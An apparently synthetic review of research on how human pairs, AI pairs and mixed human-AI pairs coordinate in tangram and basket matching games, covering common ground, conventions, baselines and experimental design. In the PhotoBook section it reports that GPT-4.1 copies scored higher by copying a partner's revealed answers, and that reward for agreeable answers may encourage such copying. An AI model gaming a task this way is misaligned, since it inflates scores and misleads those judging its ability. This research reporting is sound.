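# How people coordinate with human and AI partners on shared tasks

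## What changes when a human partner is replaced by an AI

To coordinate on a shared task, each person must act in a way that fits what the other is doing, without direct access to the other's thoughts. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how pairs of people do this. Now that AI models can hold a conversation and interpret pictures, researchers replace one or both people with a model and compare the results.

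The basic experiment gives the same task to human pairs, AI pairs, and mixed pairs of one person and one AI system. The task is often a matching game in which both partners see the same set of odd pictures that have no ordinary names. The director knows which picture is the target and describes it, and the matcher has to pick it out. They go through the same pictures several times, and the researchers measure the pair's success (the share of pictures the matcher gets right), its effort (words and turns), and how both change from round to round. The change matters because two pairs may be equally accurate even though one has agreed on short names and the other still uses a paragraph-long description every time.

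Pairs of one human and one AI tend to do worse than human pairs at referential communication games. They were less accurate in both *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used photographs of baskets, and *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), which used abstract figures. The ranking can reverse on other tasks. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), people wrote advertisements with either a person or an AI, and those working with an AI produced more advertisements.

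### How two people settle on a name

The theory behind the matching game comes from research on people. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated pairs of students with a screen between them and gave each student the same 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure made of a few geometric shapes and vaguely resembling a person or animal. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to lay out the cards in a given order. They did this six times, with a new order each time. The eight pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards.

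Across all eight pairs, directors went from 41 words per figure on the first trial to 8 on the last, and from 3.7 turns per figure to about one. For example, one director described a figure on the first trial as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". On the second trial, the director asked, "the person ice skating that has two arms?", and from the fourth trial on said "the ice skater".

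Having fewer cards left to confuse does not fully explain why directors grew briefer. On the first trial, descriptions shrank by 4.6 words per position as the layout filled. If the shrinking set explained all of the change, the slope would have been just as steep on the sixth trial, but by then it had flattened to 0.4 words because the pairs already had names that picked out each card from the full set. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding by Krauss and Weinheimer that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could talk back.

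They explain this by arguing that a reference takes two people. The director gives a description, and the matcher accepts it, asks for more, or proposes something else. The pair moves on once both believe that the matcher has understood. On the first trial, only 18% of placements were completed with one simple description and a plain "okay", compared with 84% on the last.

The general vocabulary comes from *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991). Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that partners share, and believe they share. Partners add to it through grounding, which means giving and seeking evidence that they have understood each other to a standard "sufficient for current purposes". This evidence can be an "uh huh", a fitting reply or simply continued attention. How much is enough depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues note that air traffic control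 may call for perfect accuracy, while small talk in a checkout line calls for little more than politeness.

People also try to minimise the pair's total effort, which Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs call the principle of least collaborative effort. It explains why a director will offer a description that may well be too vague, because a quick "Putting a shoe on?" from the matcher can take the pair less effort than a perfect description would have. The principle assumes that communicating takes effort for both partners. Jones and colleagues point out that speaking and listening take effort for people, whereas a language model has no comparable pressure to be brief.

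"The ice skater" is a convention in the broad sense used in several of the AI experiments, meaning a way of referring or acting that partners settle on and then rely on. In 1996, Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called a convention that holds for only one pair a "conceptual pact". Someone who walked in during the sixth trial would have no particular reason to call that figure an ice skater. A pact is also temporary, and the pair can renegotiate it.

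### Why two competent partners can fail together

A very small game shows why the results of a human-AI pair need not fall between those of a human pair and an AI pair.

Two partners each choose signal A or signal B without talking, and they succeed if they choose the same one. Neither signal is better than the other. Suppose people pick A with probability 0.9 and AI systems pick A with probability 0.1. Two people match when both pick A or both pick B:

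0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Two AI systems match equally often, mostly on B. For a person and an AI the sum is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Each same-type pair succeeds 82% of the time, and the mixed pair succeeds 18% of the time. None of the players in this game lacks skill. Their success rate depends on how they are paired, so no test of one player alone would have predicted it.

Researchers who study coordination without communication use the same calculation. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) define the coordination index as the chance that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. For the people in the toy game, the index is 0.82. Aharon and colleagues warn that AI systems may fail to coordinate if different options stand out to them, "even when each agent is individually competent".

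The mixed-pair shortfall is the average score of the two same-type pairs minus the score of the mixed pair. In the toy game, it is 82 − 18 = 64 points. With two signals, it always equals the square of the difference between the two habits, here (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64, so it is zero only when people and AI systems lean the same way to the same degree. Real partners can also notice failures and adjust, which is another reason to run several rounds and see whether the gap closes.

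Mixed human-AI pairs can score below the average of human pairs and AI pairs because the partners differ in skill, even when their habits are compatible. Suppose each partner has a separate job and the pair succeeds only if both jobs go right. If people get theirs right 90% of the time and AI systems 50%, human pairs succeed 81% of the time, AI pairs 25% and mixed pairs 45%. Mixed pairs then fall 8 points short of the 53% average of the other two, entirely because of unequal skill, but they still score between them. A mixed pair that scores below both is much better evidence of mismatched habits.

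The same comparison can be made for teams without people. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports scores for six teams that each combined different AI models, compared with the average for the same models in single-model teams. All six mixed teams scored lower on coordination, by an average of 3.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the 64 points in the toy game. Five of the six scored higher on the parts of the task that did not reward coordination, so the lower coordination scores were not due to less capable models.

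### What each baseline answers

A mixed human-AI pair's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines which question the comparison answers. Comparing the mixed pair with a human pair shows whether replacing a colleague with an AI lowers the score. An AI pair's score shows whether the model can do the task at all. If two copies of the model succeed and the mixed pair fails, the problem is in how the human and the AI work together.

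Comparing people working with AI to people working alone shows whether the AI helps, and comparing them to the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 measurements from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The second figure is based on only 171 of the measurements, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself, and those that did may not be typical. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), found the same pattern in 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. In those experiments, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.23 worse than the better of the two.

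Neither review can show whether an AI is a worse partner than a person, because neither includes human pairs in its comparisons. The matching game, by contrast, can't have a solo baseline, because the director needs someone to describe things to.

Ju and Aral compared human pairs with mixed pairs but did not test AI pairs or people working alone, so their experiment cannot be used to measure a mixed-pair shortfall. Which kind of pair produced more depends on whether output is counted per worker or per pair. In October 2024, with GPT-4o as the AI partner, people in mixed pairs produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs. But human pairs, which have two workers, produced about a third more per pair. An employer who pays by the hour will care about output per worker, while someone who already has two people available may care about output per pair.

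### Design choices that limit what a comparison can show

Ju and Aral randomly assigned people to a human or an AI partner, as did Jones and colleagues. If people had chosen their partners, those who enjoy working with AI would have ended up in the mixed pairs, and their enthusiasm would have been mistaken for an effect of the partner. Dropouts can bring back some of this bias because a human pair, unlike a mixed pair, has two people who could leave and break it up. Of the 168 students Jones and colleagues recruited, 59 did not finish, and Ju and Aral excluded 83 human sessions in which one of the two people had dropped out or timed out. The people in the remaining human pairs may be a little more persistent than those in the mixed pairs.

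What people are told about their partner matters too. Jones and colleagues spoke only of a "partner". Zeng and colleagues told recruits that the partner would be a person or an AI, without saying which, and Ju and Aral waited until after the task to reveal what the partner was. Withholding this information is meant to keep people's opinions of AI from affecting the result, but it works only if they do not guess, and they often do. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 83% of those who played with GPT-5 in October 2025 thought it was an AI. Once people guess, they may be reacting to the partner's behaviour or to their belief about what it is, and the score alone cannot separate the two.

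Roles can stay fixed or alternate. In the basket experiment, the director kept that role throughout, so the mixed pairs fall into two groups, people directing an AI and an AI directing people. This split helps locate a failure, but the results from one group alone can mislead. If people were the better matchers and AI systems the better directors, a person directing an AI would combine the weaker director with the weaker matcher, and the pair could score below both same-type pairs even if their habits didn't conflict. Jones and colleagues had partners swap roles every round. Swapping evens out these differences and lets each partner take up the other's wording, but it makes it harder to tell which role caused the trouble.

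The last choice concerns the AI pair, which in most of these experiments consists of two copies of one model. The copies start with the same habits, unlike two human strangers. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a tangram game, then created artificial pairs by combining rounds from different pairs, matched for the target and the stage of the game. The artificial partners' wording overlapped as much as that of real partners. When they did the same with recordings of human pairs, the real partners shared more wording than the artificial ones, and the difference grew as the game went on. The people were forming pacts with their partners, whereas the copies would have used much the same words with any other copy.

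A high score for an AI pair may reflect shared training more than any ability to adapt to a partner. A few trials with pairs of different models are consistent with this. Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro and with Claude Opus 4.5, at most twice in each arrangement, and these pairs were less accurate than pairs of GPT-5.2 copies. Aharon and colleagues also found that models from the same family coordinate better, because their answers vary less.

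### Four explanations

Researchers have offered four explanations for how human-AI pairs perform. First, the AI partner may fail to build common ground with anyone, whether a person or a copy of itself. Second, people and AI systems may each form workable conventions with their own kind, but the two sets of conventions do not match. Third, agents trained through self-play, with copies of themselves as partners, may misjudge people because their training fits them to partners who act as they do. Finally, people may work differently with an AI partner, giving more instructions, delegating more and making less small talk, and this helps them on some kinds of work.

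## The view that AI partners fail to build common ground

An AI playing the matching game has a word-for-word record of everything the two partners have typed since the first round, which no human player has. Zeng and colleagues argue that the model they tested, GPT-5.2, does not use this record to track what its partner needs. It could describe a basket well and answer a question about it, but it kept giving full descriptions of baskets that the pair had sorted out two rounds earlier, and it sometimes changed a description that had worked. It did this with copies of itself as well as with people, so Zeng and colleagues attribute the problem to an inability to build common ground with anyone, rather than to a clash between human and AI habits.

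### The basket experiment

The task is Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's card game with photographs of baskets instead of tangrams, and typing instead of speech. The matcher has to put 12 baskets in order and sees them mixed with six others, so that the last one can't be found by elimination. (The paper's text mentions four extra baskets, but its pictures and prompts show six.) Both partners can type as often as they like. They play four rounds with the same baskets in a new order each time, and see their score after each round.

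Zeng and colleagues tested all four combinations of human and AI in the two roles, with 89 pairs and 103 people. They set GPT-5.2's reasoning to "none" to keep the chat at a natural pace, but had it write down likely confusions before each message. They also told it to be "concise but informative".

The table gives the average change from one round to the next. Lexical overlap is the share of a description's words that the director also used for the same basket in the previous round. An asterisk marks a statistically significant trend.

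| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy (points) | Words | Turns | Lexical overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | +4.0* | −74.9* | −4.1* | 0.0 |
| Person | AI | 22 | −1.1 | −129.1 | −5.7* | 0.0 |
| AI | Person | 17 | −15.3* | −24.7 | +0.2 | −0.1* |
| AI | AI | 18 | −5.3* | +10.6 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

Human pairs placed 80% of the baskets correctly in the first round and over 90% in the last, and they typed less each round. AI pairs fell from 92% to 77%. They used about 1,350 words in the first round, roughly three times as many as the human pairs, and about 1,380 in the last.

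Lexical overlap was high in both groups, above 50% for human pairs and around 60% for AI pairs, but for different reasons. People shortened their descriptions and kept the words that had worked, while the AI directors repeated most of a very long description.

The human benchmark comes from fairly careful players, because the researchers removed sessions in which people cheated or ignored the instructions. They offered places to 53 human pairs and ended up with usable data from 32.

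### Why it matters who directs

When the AI directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by 15.3 percentage points a round. At that rate, it would drop about 46 points over three steps, to roughly 40% in the final round. When a person directed the AI, accuracy was the lowest of all four groups in the first round and never improved, though it did not fall sharply. These pairs also put in more effort, using more words and more turns than any other group in every round.

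The likely reason is that only the director knows which basket is the target. A person directing an AI can keep answering its questions until it finds the right basket, though this takes a lot of typing. For example, one director described a basket shaped like a rabbit facing the camera. The AI matcher placed it and asked whether it had little feet and a pink nose. In the next round, the director mentioned the rabbit's red eyes, and the AI asked about the feet again. By the third round, the director was mentioning the feet before the AI asked.

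A person following an AI's directions has no such remedy, because they have nothing to check the description against. In one of these dialogues, the target was a deep, rounded basket with a dark handle, easily confused with another in the set. In the first round, the AI described the handle and a band under the rim. The matcher replied that two baskets fit that description, and that one was lighter and had a larger band. The AI told the matcher to choose the darker one with the narrower band, and the matcher placed it correctly.

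In the second round the AI returned to something close to its original description, without the comparison that had helped the matcher identify the basket. The matcher had to ask what the band looked like, whether it went around the top, whether the body had tan rings and whether the band had a zigzag pattern. They found the right basket again. In the third round the AI described a different basket, one shaped like a cat's head, and the matcher typed "done". In the fourth it described a basket that the matcher had already placed. When the matcher pointed this out, the AI answered "Got it" and said that the placement was correct, but it never described the real target.

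A human pair had trouble with the same two baskets. In a later round, the director called one of them "the one we worked hard on last time". This is a good example of what Zeng and colleagues mean by using common ground, because the description is useless to anyone who wasn't there.

After the game, people rated their partners from 1 to 5 on capability, helpfulness, understanding, adaptability and whether the collaboration had improved. Average ratings ranged from 4.25 to 4.88 for human partners and from 2.12 to 3.18 for AI partners. People working under an AI director gave the lowest average rating, 2.12, on whether the collaboration had improved. Participants had already seen their scores when they rated their partners, so the ratings may partly reflect how badly the game had gone.

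### How often models check understanding

If models generally fail to build common ground, they should also fail outside a laboratory game. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looked for this failure in real conversations with OpenAI models, taken from Bing Chat and a public collection called WildChat. It compared these with MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn by its role in building mutual understanding, such as asking for clarification or correcting a mistake, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

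Their best-known result is that users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and models in only 2%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who played the assistant in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. Assistants, whether human or AI, may ask for clarification less often than users do.

Other differences remain clearer when models are compared with human assistants. Models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as their assistant when it was a model, and 1.7 times as many when it was a person. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model, compared with 3% with a person. The collections cover different tasks, so some of these differences may come from what people were asking for.

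Problems also tended to recur within a conversation. In WildChat, users began 12% of conversations by trying to fix a problem, and after such a turn, they tried to fix a problem again in their next turn 30% of the time. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but a hard request that repeatedly goes wrong could produce the same pattern.

Shaikh and colleagues then built a test from 1,740 opening requests, most of which, by their prediction, called for a question from the assistant. Models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked the right kind of question in about 2% of those cases. The prediction is debatable for some items, such as "What causes tailbone pain?", because many people who type that would like an answer. Still, models could ask questions but rarely did so unless prompted to. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored 54% overall when the researchers prompted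 it to ask questions where their predictor expected trouble, while the best model without such help scored 27%.

Zeng and colleagues argue that models confirm and clarify when a prompt tells them to, but do not adjust the amount to what the partner needs. This would explain both why the chatbots asked too little and why the AI matcher in the basket experiment asked far too many questions. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, make a related distinction between what two partners could share because both can see it and what they have established by referring to it and confirming it. They found that some vision-language models overestimate common ground.

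Having AI partners ask more questions would not necessarily solve the problem. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the further concern that answering an assistant's clarifying questions may make people feel understood and therefore less inclined to check what it tells them next.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve picture puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner knew the target pattern and the other had to build it from four of 24 pieces. The puzzles reused the same pieces, but the pairs did not get more accurate. One person told the AI to rotate a piece, then had to repeat the correction for the same piece in the next puzzle. When another person asked whether a placement was right, the AI replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece.

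People did adapt to the AI. The model used ID numbers from its own software for the pieces, and some people started using them too, typing things like "put ID0 on 0,0". Poelitz and colleagues tested no human pairs, so they relied on older studies for the claim that two people would have improved.

### The PhotoBook comparison

*The PhotoBook Dataset* (2019) introduced PhotoBook, a game in which two players chat to find out which of their photographs they have in common, and about 2,500 dialogues between people playing it. In *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (2025), Imai, İnan and colleagues had copies of three models play 50 games each and compared them with the human players over three rounds. The maximum score was 18.

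| Pair | Score | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| Two copies of GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Two copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 scored close to the human level but wrote more than 50 words per turn, while people wrote between four and five. People offer a short description and wait to see whether it is enough, as the principle of least collaborative effort predicts, whereas the models described everything visible to them.

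GPT-4.1's score also overstates how well its copies understood each other. In 56 of the 150 AI rounds, both players happened to need the same sequence of answers, so a player could do well just by copying its partner. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher out of six in these rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 points higher. When Imai and colleagues told the model not to reveal its guesses, its advantage in the matching rounds fell to about a quarter of a point.

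They suggest several causes in the models' training. Models learn from millions of captions that each describe one image completely, but from very few long collaborations. Human raters reward agreeable answers, which may encourage copying. Producing extra words also takes a model almost no effort. These explanations are plausible, but their experiment did not vary the training, so it cannot show which cause matters.

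### How much of the failure came from the set-up

Some of the lost accuracy in the basket game has little to do with common ground. In later rounds, the AI director sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. If it swaps two baskets, a matcher who understands both descriptions will still put both in the wrong place. This is a failure to track the task rather than the partner. The wrong order could also explain part of the drop in lexical overlap, since a description of the wrong basket will share few words with the last round's description of the right one. Zeng and colleagues name the wrong order as one of two causes of the steep fall in accuracy under AI directors, but they did not count how many errors it produced.

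Their prompts also encouraged the excessive confirmation. The matcher had to prepare a question before every message, and if only one basket seemed to fit, the question had to be about a distinctive feature. The instructions said to ask it only "if needed", and a partner with good judgement would have stopped asking by the third round. But the instructions still partly explain why a model kept asking about a rabbit's feet.

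The most serious problem concerns memory. GPT-5.2 received the text of earlier rounds without the pictures, on the reasoning that people could no longer see the old pictures either. But people remember what they saw, while a model has no memory outside its input, so GPT-5.2 had the words without the baskets they referred to. Each new picture also came with text stating that feedback from the previous round "shows DIFFERENT baskets", when they were the same 12 in a new order. Taken literally, this gave the model no reason to reuse or shorten an old description.

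Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, ran the game again after correcting these problems. Cameron Jones, who led the tangram experiment with the apparently opposite result for AI pairs, joined the team. The team tested 40 AI pairs over five rounds. Both partners were GPT-5.2 in half the pairs and the newer GPT-5.5 in the other half. The models now saw the pictures from earlier rounds, with correct and incorrect placements marked, and were told that the same baskets would return.

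Accuracy was now high in every condition, but the AI pairs were still wordy. With the original advice to be concise but informative, GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251 words a round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and these counts fell only modestly as the game went on. The decline in accuracy among AI pairs therefore seems to have come from the first set-up, while the failure to shorten messages seems to come from the models themselves. The researchers changed several things at once, so it's unclear which one restored accuracy. They also tested no people, so it's unknown whether a human matcher would still have trouble following the improved AI director.

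Wang and colleagues, whose GPT-5 pairs did keep the earlier pictures, also report that errors clustered late in the game. This may be an artefact of stopping each session as soon as the describer gave away the target's label. The 45 pairs had 45 failed rounds in total, so most failures may have been the last round of a session.

In the other half of the follow-up, the researchers told the director to be "AS SHORT AS POSSIBLE" and to use one or two words in later rounds. GPT-5.5 then used 76% fewer words. By the fifth round, it described all 12 baskets in a total of 33 words and reused every word from the round before, with 97.5% accuracy. GPT-5.2 used 63% fewer words and finished at 92.5% accuracy.

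Whether this counts against the original view depends on how one interprets the shortening. Zeng and colleagues regard it as following instructions. Two people shorten a name because each has seen that the other understands it, whereas the models did so because they were told to. Two copies of one model will also easily accept the same label anyway. With a partner who sees the basket differently, an early two-word label could do harm.

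However, a model has no reason of its own to be brief, and this prompt supplied one by stating that the director's partner had to wait half a second for every character. The prompt also dictated the length of the labels, though, so the experiment can't show whether a reason to be brief would have been enough. A much better test would tell the director about the delay and leave it to decide when a shorter name was safe.

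Only GPT-5.2 was tested in the full design with people; the short trials with other models or more reasoning used only AI pairs. Other models are probably wordy too. Late in the game, Wang and colleagues' GPT-5 pairs were still using about 90% of the content words they had started with, while human pairs were using about 30%. *TRACE* (2026) cites Zhao and Conwell (2025), in which pairs of five other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also failed to form conventions the way people do.

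Models differ much more in how they respond when a partner questions them. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models mathematical word problems and then asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4o kept more than 99% of its correct answers to solvable problems, but also over 70% of its wrong ones. A model from DeepSeek kept only 57% of its correct answers. A confused human matcher might therefore have a very different experience with another AI director.

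The result hardest to reconcile with this view comes from the basket experiment itself. The same AI director lost 5.3 points a round when the matcher was a copy of itself and 15.3 when the matcher was a person. If the losses came only from the AI's inability to build common ground, replacing one of the two AIs with someone who can build it should have reduced them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an AI matcher presumably doesn't expect grounding and isn't frustrated by its absence, while some people asked questions, made no progress and gave up.

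There may also be a simpler reason. AI matchers tended to repeat the whole description and the number of the slot they had filled, while human matchers typed "done". The repetition is tedious to read, but it leaves a running record of the game in the transcript, which is the AI director's only memory. Under either explanation, how badly the AI director did depended on who was replying to it.

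## The view that people and AI form conventions that do not match

Jones and colleagues found that GPT-5 did badly with people but almost perfectly with a copy of itself, while people did well with each other. If the model couldn't build common ground with anyone, it should have done badly with its copy too. The researchers argue that the ability to form conventions depends on the pair rather than on either member alone. To settle on a name for an item, partners need compatible ways of seeing it, so that each can understand the other's description and build on it. On this view, people and models lack that compatibility.

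### Ten tangrams and fifty turns

In the first of their two experiments, both partners saw the same 10 tangrams, all roughly human in shape. The director typed a description of the marked figure, and the matcher, who could not ask questions, clicked on one. Both then saw which figure was the target and which one the matcher had chosen. Partners swapped roles every turn and played 50 turns in five blocks. Each figure was the target once per block. The results cover 109 students and GPT-5 as of October 2025, with its reasoning set to "low". The model received the same instructions as the students, plus some on how to format its answers.

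| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, last block | Words per description, last block | Lexical overlap, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 | about twice the human figure |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 | 0.30 |

Human pairs started at 20 words and cut that to six. AI pairs started at 58 and barely changed, but their accuracy jumped to 86% in the second block. (In the first basket experiment, AI pairs got worse from round to round.)

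Lexical overlap here is the number of different words that two successive descriptions of a figure share, divided by the number of different words in the two combined. Shortening a description lowers the score even when the director adds no new words. A director who cuts a description from 20 different words to six of those words scores 0.3. Some of the AI pairs' lead over human pairs therefore comes from the AI pairs never shortening their descriptions. Shortening does not explain the mixed pairs' low score, because their descriptions stayed long.

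The pairs also used different kinds of descriptions. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to classify each description as an analogy (such as "the ice skater"), geometric (listing shapes and positions) or a mixture of the two. In human pairs, 68% were analogies and 12% were geometric. In AI pairs, only 5% were analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% were mixtures. In human-AI pairs, 24% were analogies, 23% were geometric and 52% were mixtures.

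The comparison between AI pairs and mixed pairs matters most for the theory. If conventions depend on working out what a partner is thinking, which people do better than language models, mixed pairs should do better than AI pairs. If conventions depend on seeing the figures in the same way, two copies of a model should do better than a person and a model. The AI pairs did better on both accuracy and overlap, as the second explanation predicts.

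### How large the gap is and when it appears

In the first block, mixed pairs were 14.5 points below the average of the two kinds of same-type pair ((81 + 56) / 2 − 54). In the last block, that average was (93 + 99) / 2 = 96%, and mixed pairs were about 26 points below it.

The mixed pairs' shortfall grew only because the AI pairs improved so much, not because the mixed pairs failed to learn. Mixed pairs started 27 points behind human pairs and finished 23 points behind, so most of that gap was there before any figure had come up a second time. These results don't show that mixed pairs learned as well as human pairs, because the human pairs had less room to improve.

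Unequal skill can't explain the last-block score. Suppose a turn succeeds only if the director describes the figure well and the matcher interprets the description well, and that each player's success rate in each role is the same with any partner. Call a person's rates as director and matcher *p* and *q*, and the model's *r* and *s*. Human pairs then succeed at a rate of *pq* and AI pairs at a rate of *rs*. Because the partners take turns directing, a mixed pair averages (*ps* + *rq*) / 2. An average of two numbers is never below the square root of their product, so the mixed pair should score at least

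√(*pq* × *rs*) = √(0.93 × 0.99) ≈ 0.96

Even if people and GPT-5 had trouble with entirely different figures, the minimum score would only drop to 92%. People paired with GPT-5 actually scored about 70%, so these pairs have some problem that two people or two copies of GPT-5 don't have.

Part of the mismatch may come from failing to keep wording that works. Jones and colleagues compared each description with the previous one for the same figure, separating cases where the matcher had succeeded from those where the matcher had failed. People repeated what had worked and reworded what hadn't with both kinds of partner, and GPT-5 did the same with a copy of itself. When GPT-5 directed a person, how much it reworded its descriptions did not differ significantly between successes and failures (p = 0.31).

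That doesn't prove that the model ignored its human partner's successes, since a smaller effect could have gone undetected. Because the partners swapped roles, the earlier description was sometimes the person's own, and repeating it would have meant adopting a human analogy. The published examples include people proposing names that the model never adopted. Wording from another copy of the model is much easier to adopt, because the model might well have written it anyway.

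People changed their behaviour too. They wrote longer messages to the model than to other people, and they seem to have used fewer analogies. People in human pairs used analogies 68% of the time. The overall figure for mixed pairs was 24%, so if GPT-5 used analogies as rarely with people as it did with a copy of itself, the people in those pairs must have used them about 43% of the time.

### A prompt for humanlike descriptions

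The model's style may have been the whole problem, since a 56-word list of triangles is hard for a person to use and people don't turn it into a nickname. Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by telling GPT-5 to use analogies, to be very brief and to get briefer as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" followed by a list of identifying details, and end as just "leaping dancer". The researchers compared 39 pairs in which GPT-5 had this humanlike prompt with 39 in which it had the original prompt and 32 human pairs.

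The new prompt changed the style almost completely. Descriptions in mixed pairs were now as short as those in human pairs, and 53% were analogies. The model also became significantly more likely to keep wording that had succeeded. People rated it more helpful and adaptable than the model with the original prompt, and 59% took it for a person, compared with 12% for the original prompt and 84% for actual human partners.

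Accuracy improved only slightly, just reaching statistical significance (p = 0.04). Accuracy was still far below that of human pairs, and lexical overlap was also still lower. AI pairs given the same prompt used short descriptions and had very high accuracy and overlap. However, Jones and colleagues had adjusted the prompt after watching AI pairs play, so it was better tested on AI pairs than on people.

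They infer that the remaining difference lies in how people and models interpret the figures. Zeng and colleagues think the same result supports their own view, since it suggests that making a model concise doesn't give it common ground. Both readings are possible because the experiment rules out length and surface style as the explanation but doesn't measure interpretation directly.

### What else could keep accuracy down

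The model may have shortened its descriptions at the wrong moments because it was prompted to get briefer as the game went on. Two directors can have the same average description length even if one is brief about figures that still confuse the matcher. The model tended to keep successful wording, which counts against this explanation, but Jones and colleagues don't report whether it also added detail after a failure.

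The matcher's inability to ask questions may also have hurt mixed pairs more than human pairs, because a person and a model who misunderstand each other more often would gain more from asking. *TRACE* cites a 2020 tangram study by Hawkins and colleagues in which human matchers who replied before choosing made errors 20% of the time in the first round, compared with 23% for those who chose straight away. That suggests people can manage without asking, although matchers probably asked about the harder descriptions.

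GPT-5 may simply be bad at finding a tangram from a human description. *TRACE* tested six models that score how well a text fits a picture, using the first message from human directors. The models chose the right figure out of 12 between 15% and 39% of the time, compared with about 77–80% for people. These models are much simpler than GPT-5, but chat models may have a similar problem. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, the Zhao and Conwell study that *TRACE* cites, pairs of AI models scored only 10–30% even though the directors' first descriptions looked largely accurate, so the errors may have come mainly from the matchers.

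Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, found that models had trouble understanding people's descriptions even when the models did not have to describe anything themselves. They took transcripts of pairs of people matching pictures of dogs or baskets, and asked the models to put the pictures in the order the director had described. The human matchers had made no mistakes. The three strongest models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged between 46% and 77% accuracy, and reading more rounds by the same pair did not consistently improve their results. Overhearing is hard for people too. In an experiment by Schober and Clark (1989), human overhearers' accuracy rose from about 80% to about 90% over four rounds.

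A model may struggle with human analogies because it is poor at recognising what they describe or because it interprets the figures differently from people. A model with poor recognition would struggle with anyone's analogies, while one that interprets the figures differently would do well with analogies from a copy of itself and badly with human ones. The AI pairs' success with short analogies favours different interpretation, but not decisively. The feedback after each turn shows a matcher which figure "leaping dancer" refers to, so by the second block it can choose the right figure without seeing a dancer in it.

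For the same reason, the AI pairs' 99% may say little about shared ways of seeing. Jones and colleagues argue that because AI pairs started at only 56%, they must have built their conventions during the game. But Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that GPT-5 copies used much the same words as copies they had never played with. The two findings are compatible if the director's wording stays roughly fixed and the matcher learns which figure it goes with. (The second finding is also less firm than it sounds. The main test asked only whether a turn contained any shared phrase, and a turn of about 59 tokens nearly always will. A finer measure did show slightly more reuse between real partners.)

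A model with a transcript can match a repeated 56-word description to the earlier feedback, while a person would have to remember ten such descriptions. Some of the mixed pairs' trouble in the first experiment may therefore have come from people forgetting. Forgetting is a poor explanation for the second experiment, where the names were short.

### Do people and models see different things?

In *SceneGram*, Junker and Zarrieß (2025) asked people and four LLaVA models, which are open vision-language models, to name 37 tangrams. Each tangram was shown next to AI-generated images of a scene, such as a beach, or next to plain patches of colour. For one shape beside plain patches, four of ten people answered crab, two answered bowl, and the other four answered dog, seal, letter C and spaceship. The largest model answered house seven times and boat three times.

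Across the whole collection, under 30% of the models' names matched any human name for the same shape and scene. This seems to support Jones and colleagues, but there were only ten human answers to match in each case. In KiloGram, a larger collection with at least 50 descriptions per shape, 34–55% of the models' names had a match, compared with only 34–40% of the new human names. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the models kept repeating a few names, while the human figure gives rare names as much weight as common ones. Even so, people often differ in their first ideas about a tangram, and human pairs still form conventions.

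So two partners can have compatible ways of seeing without thinking of the same name, but each probably needs to be able to see the resemblance once the other points it out. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, tested this with people who had never met the original players. Shown the chat from a single turn of someone else's game, they picked the right tangram out of 12 in 62% of cases, compared with 8% by guessing. Outsiders can often work out a group's unusual names, and they found it easier when a description resembled those that other groups had used.

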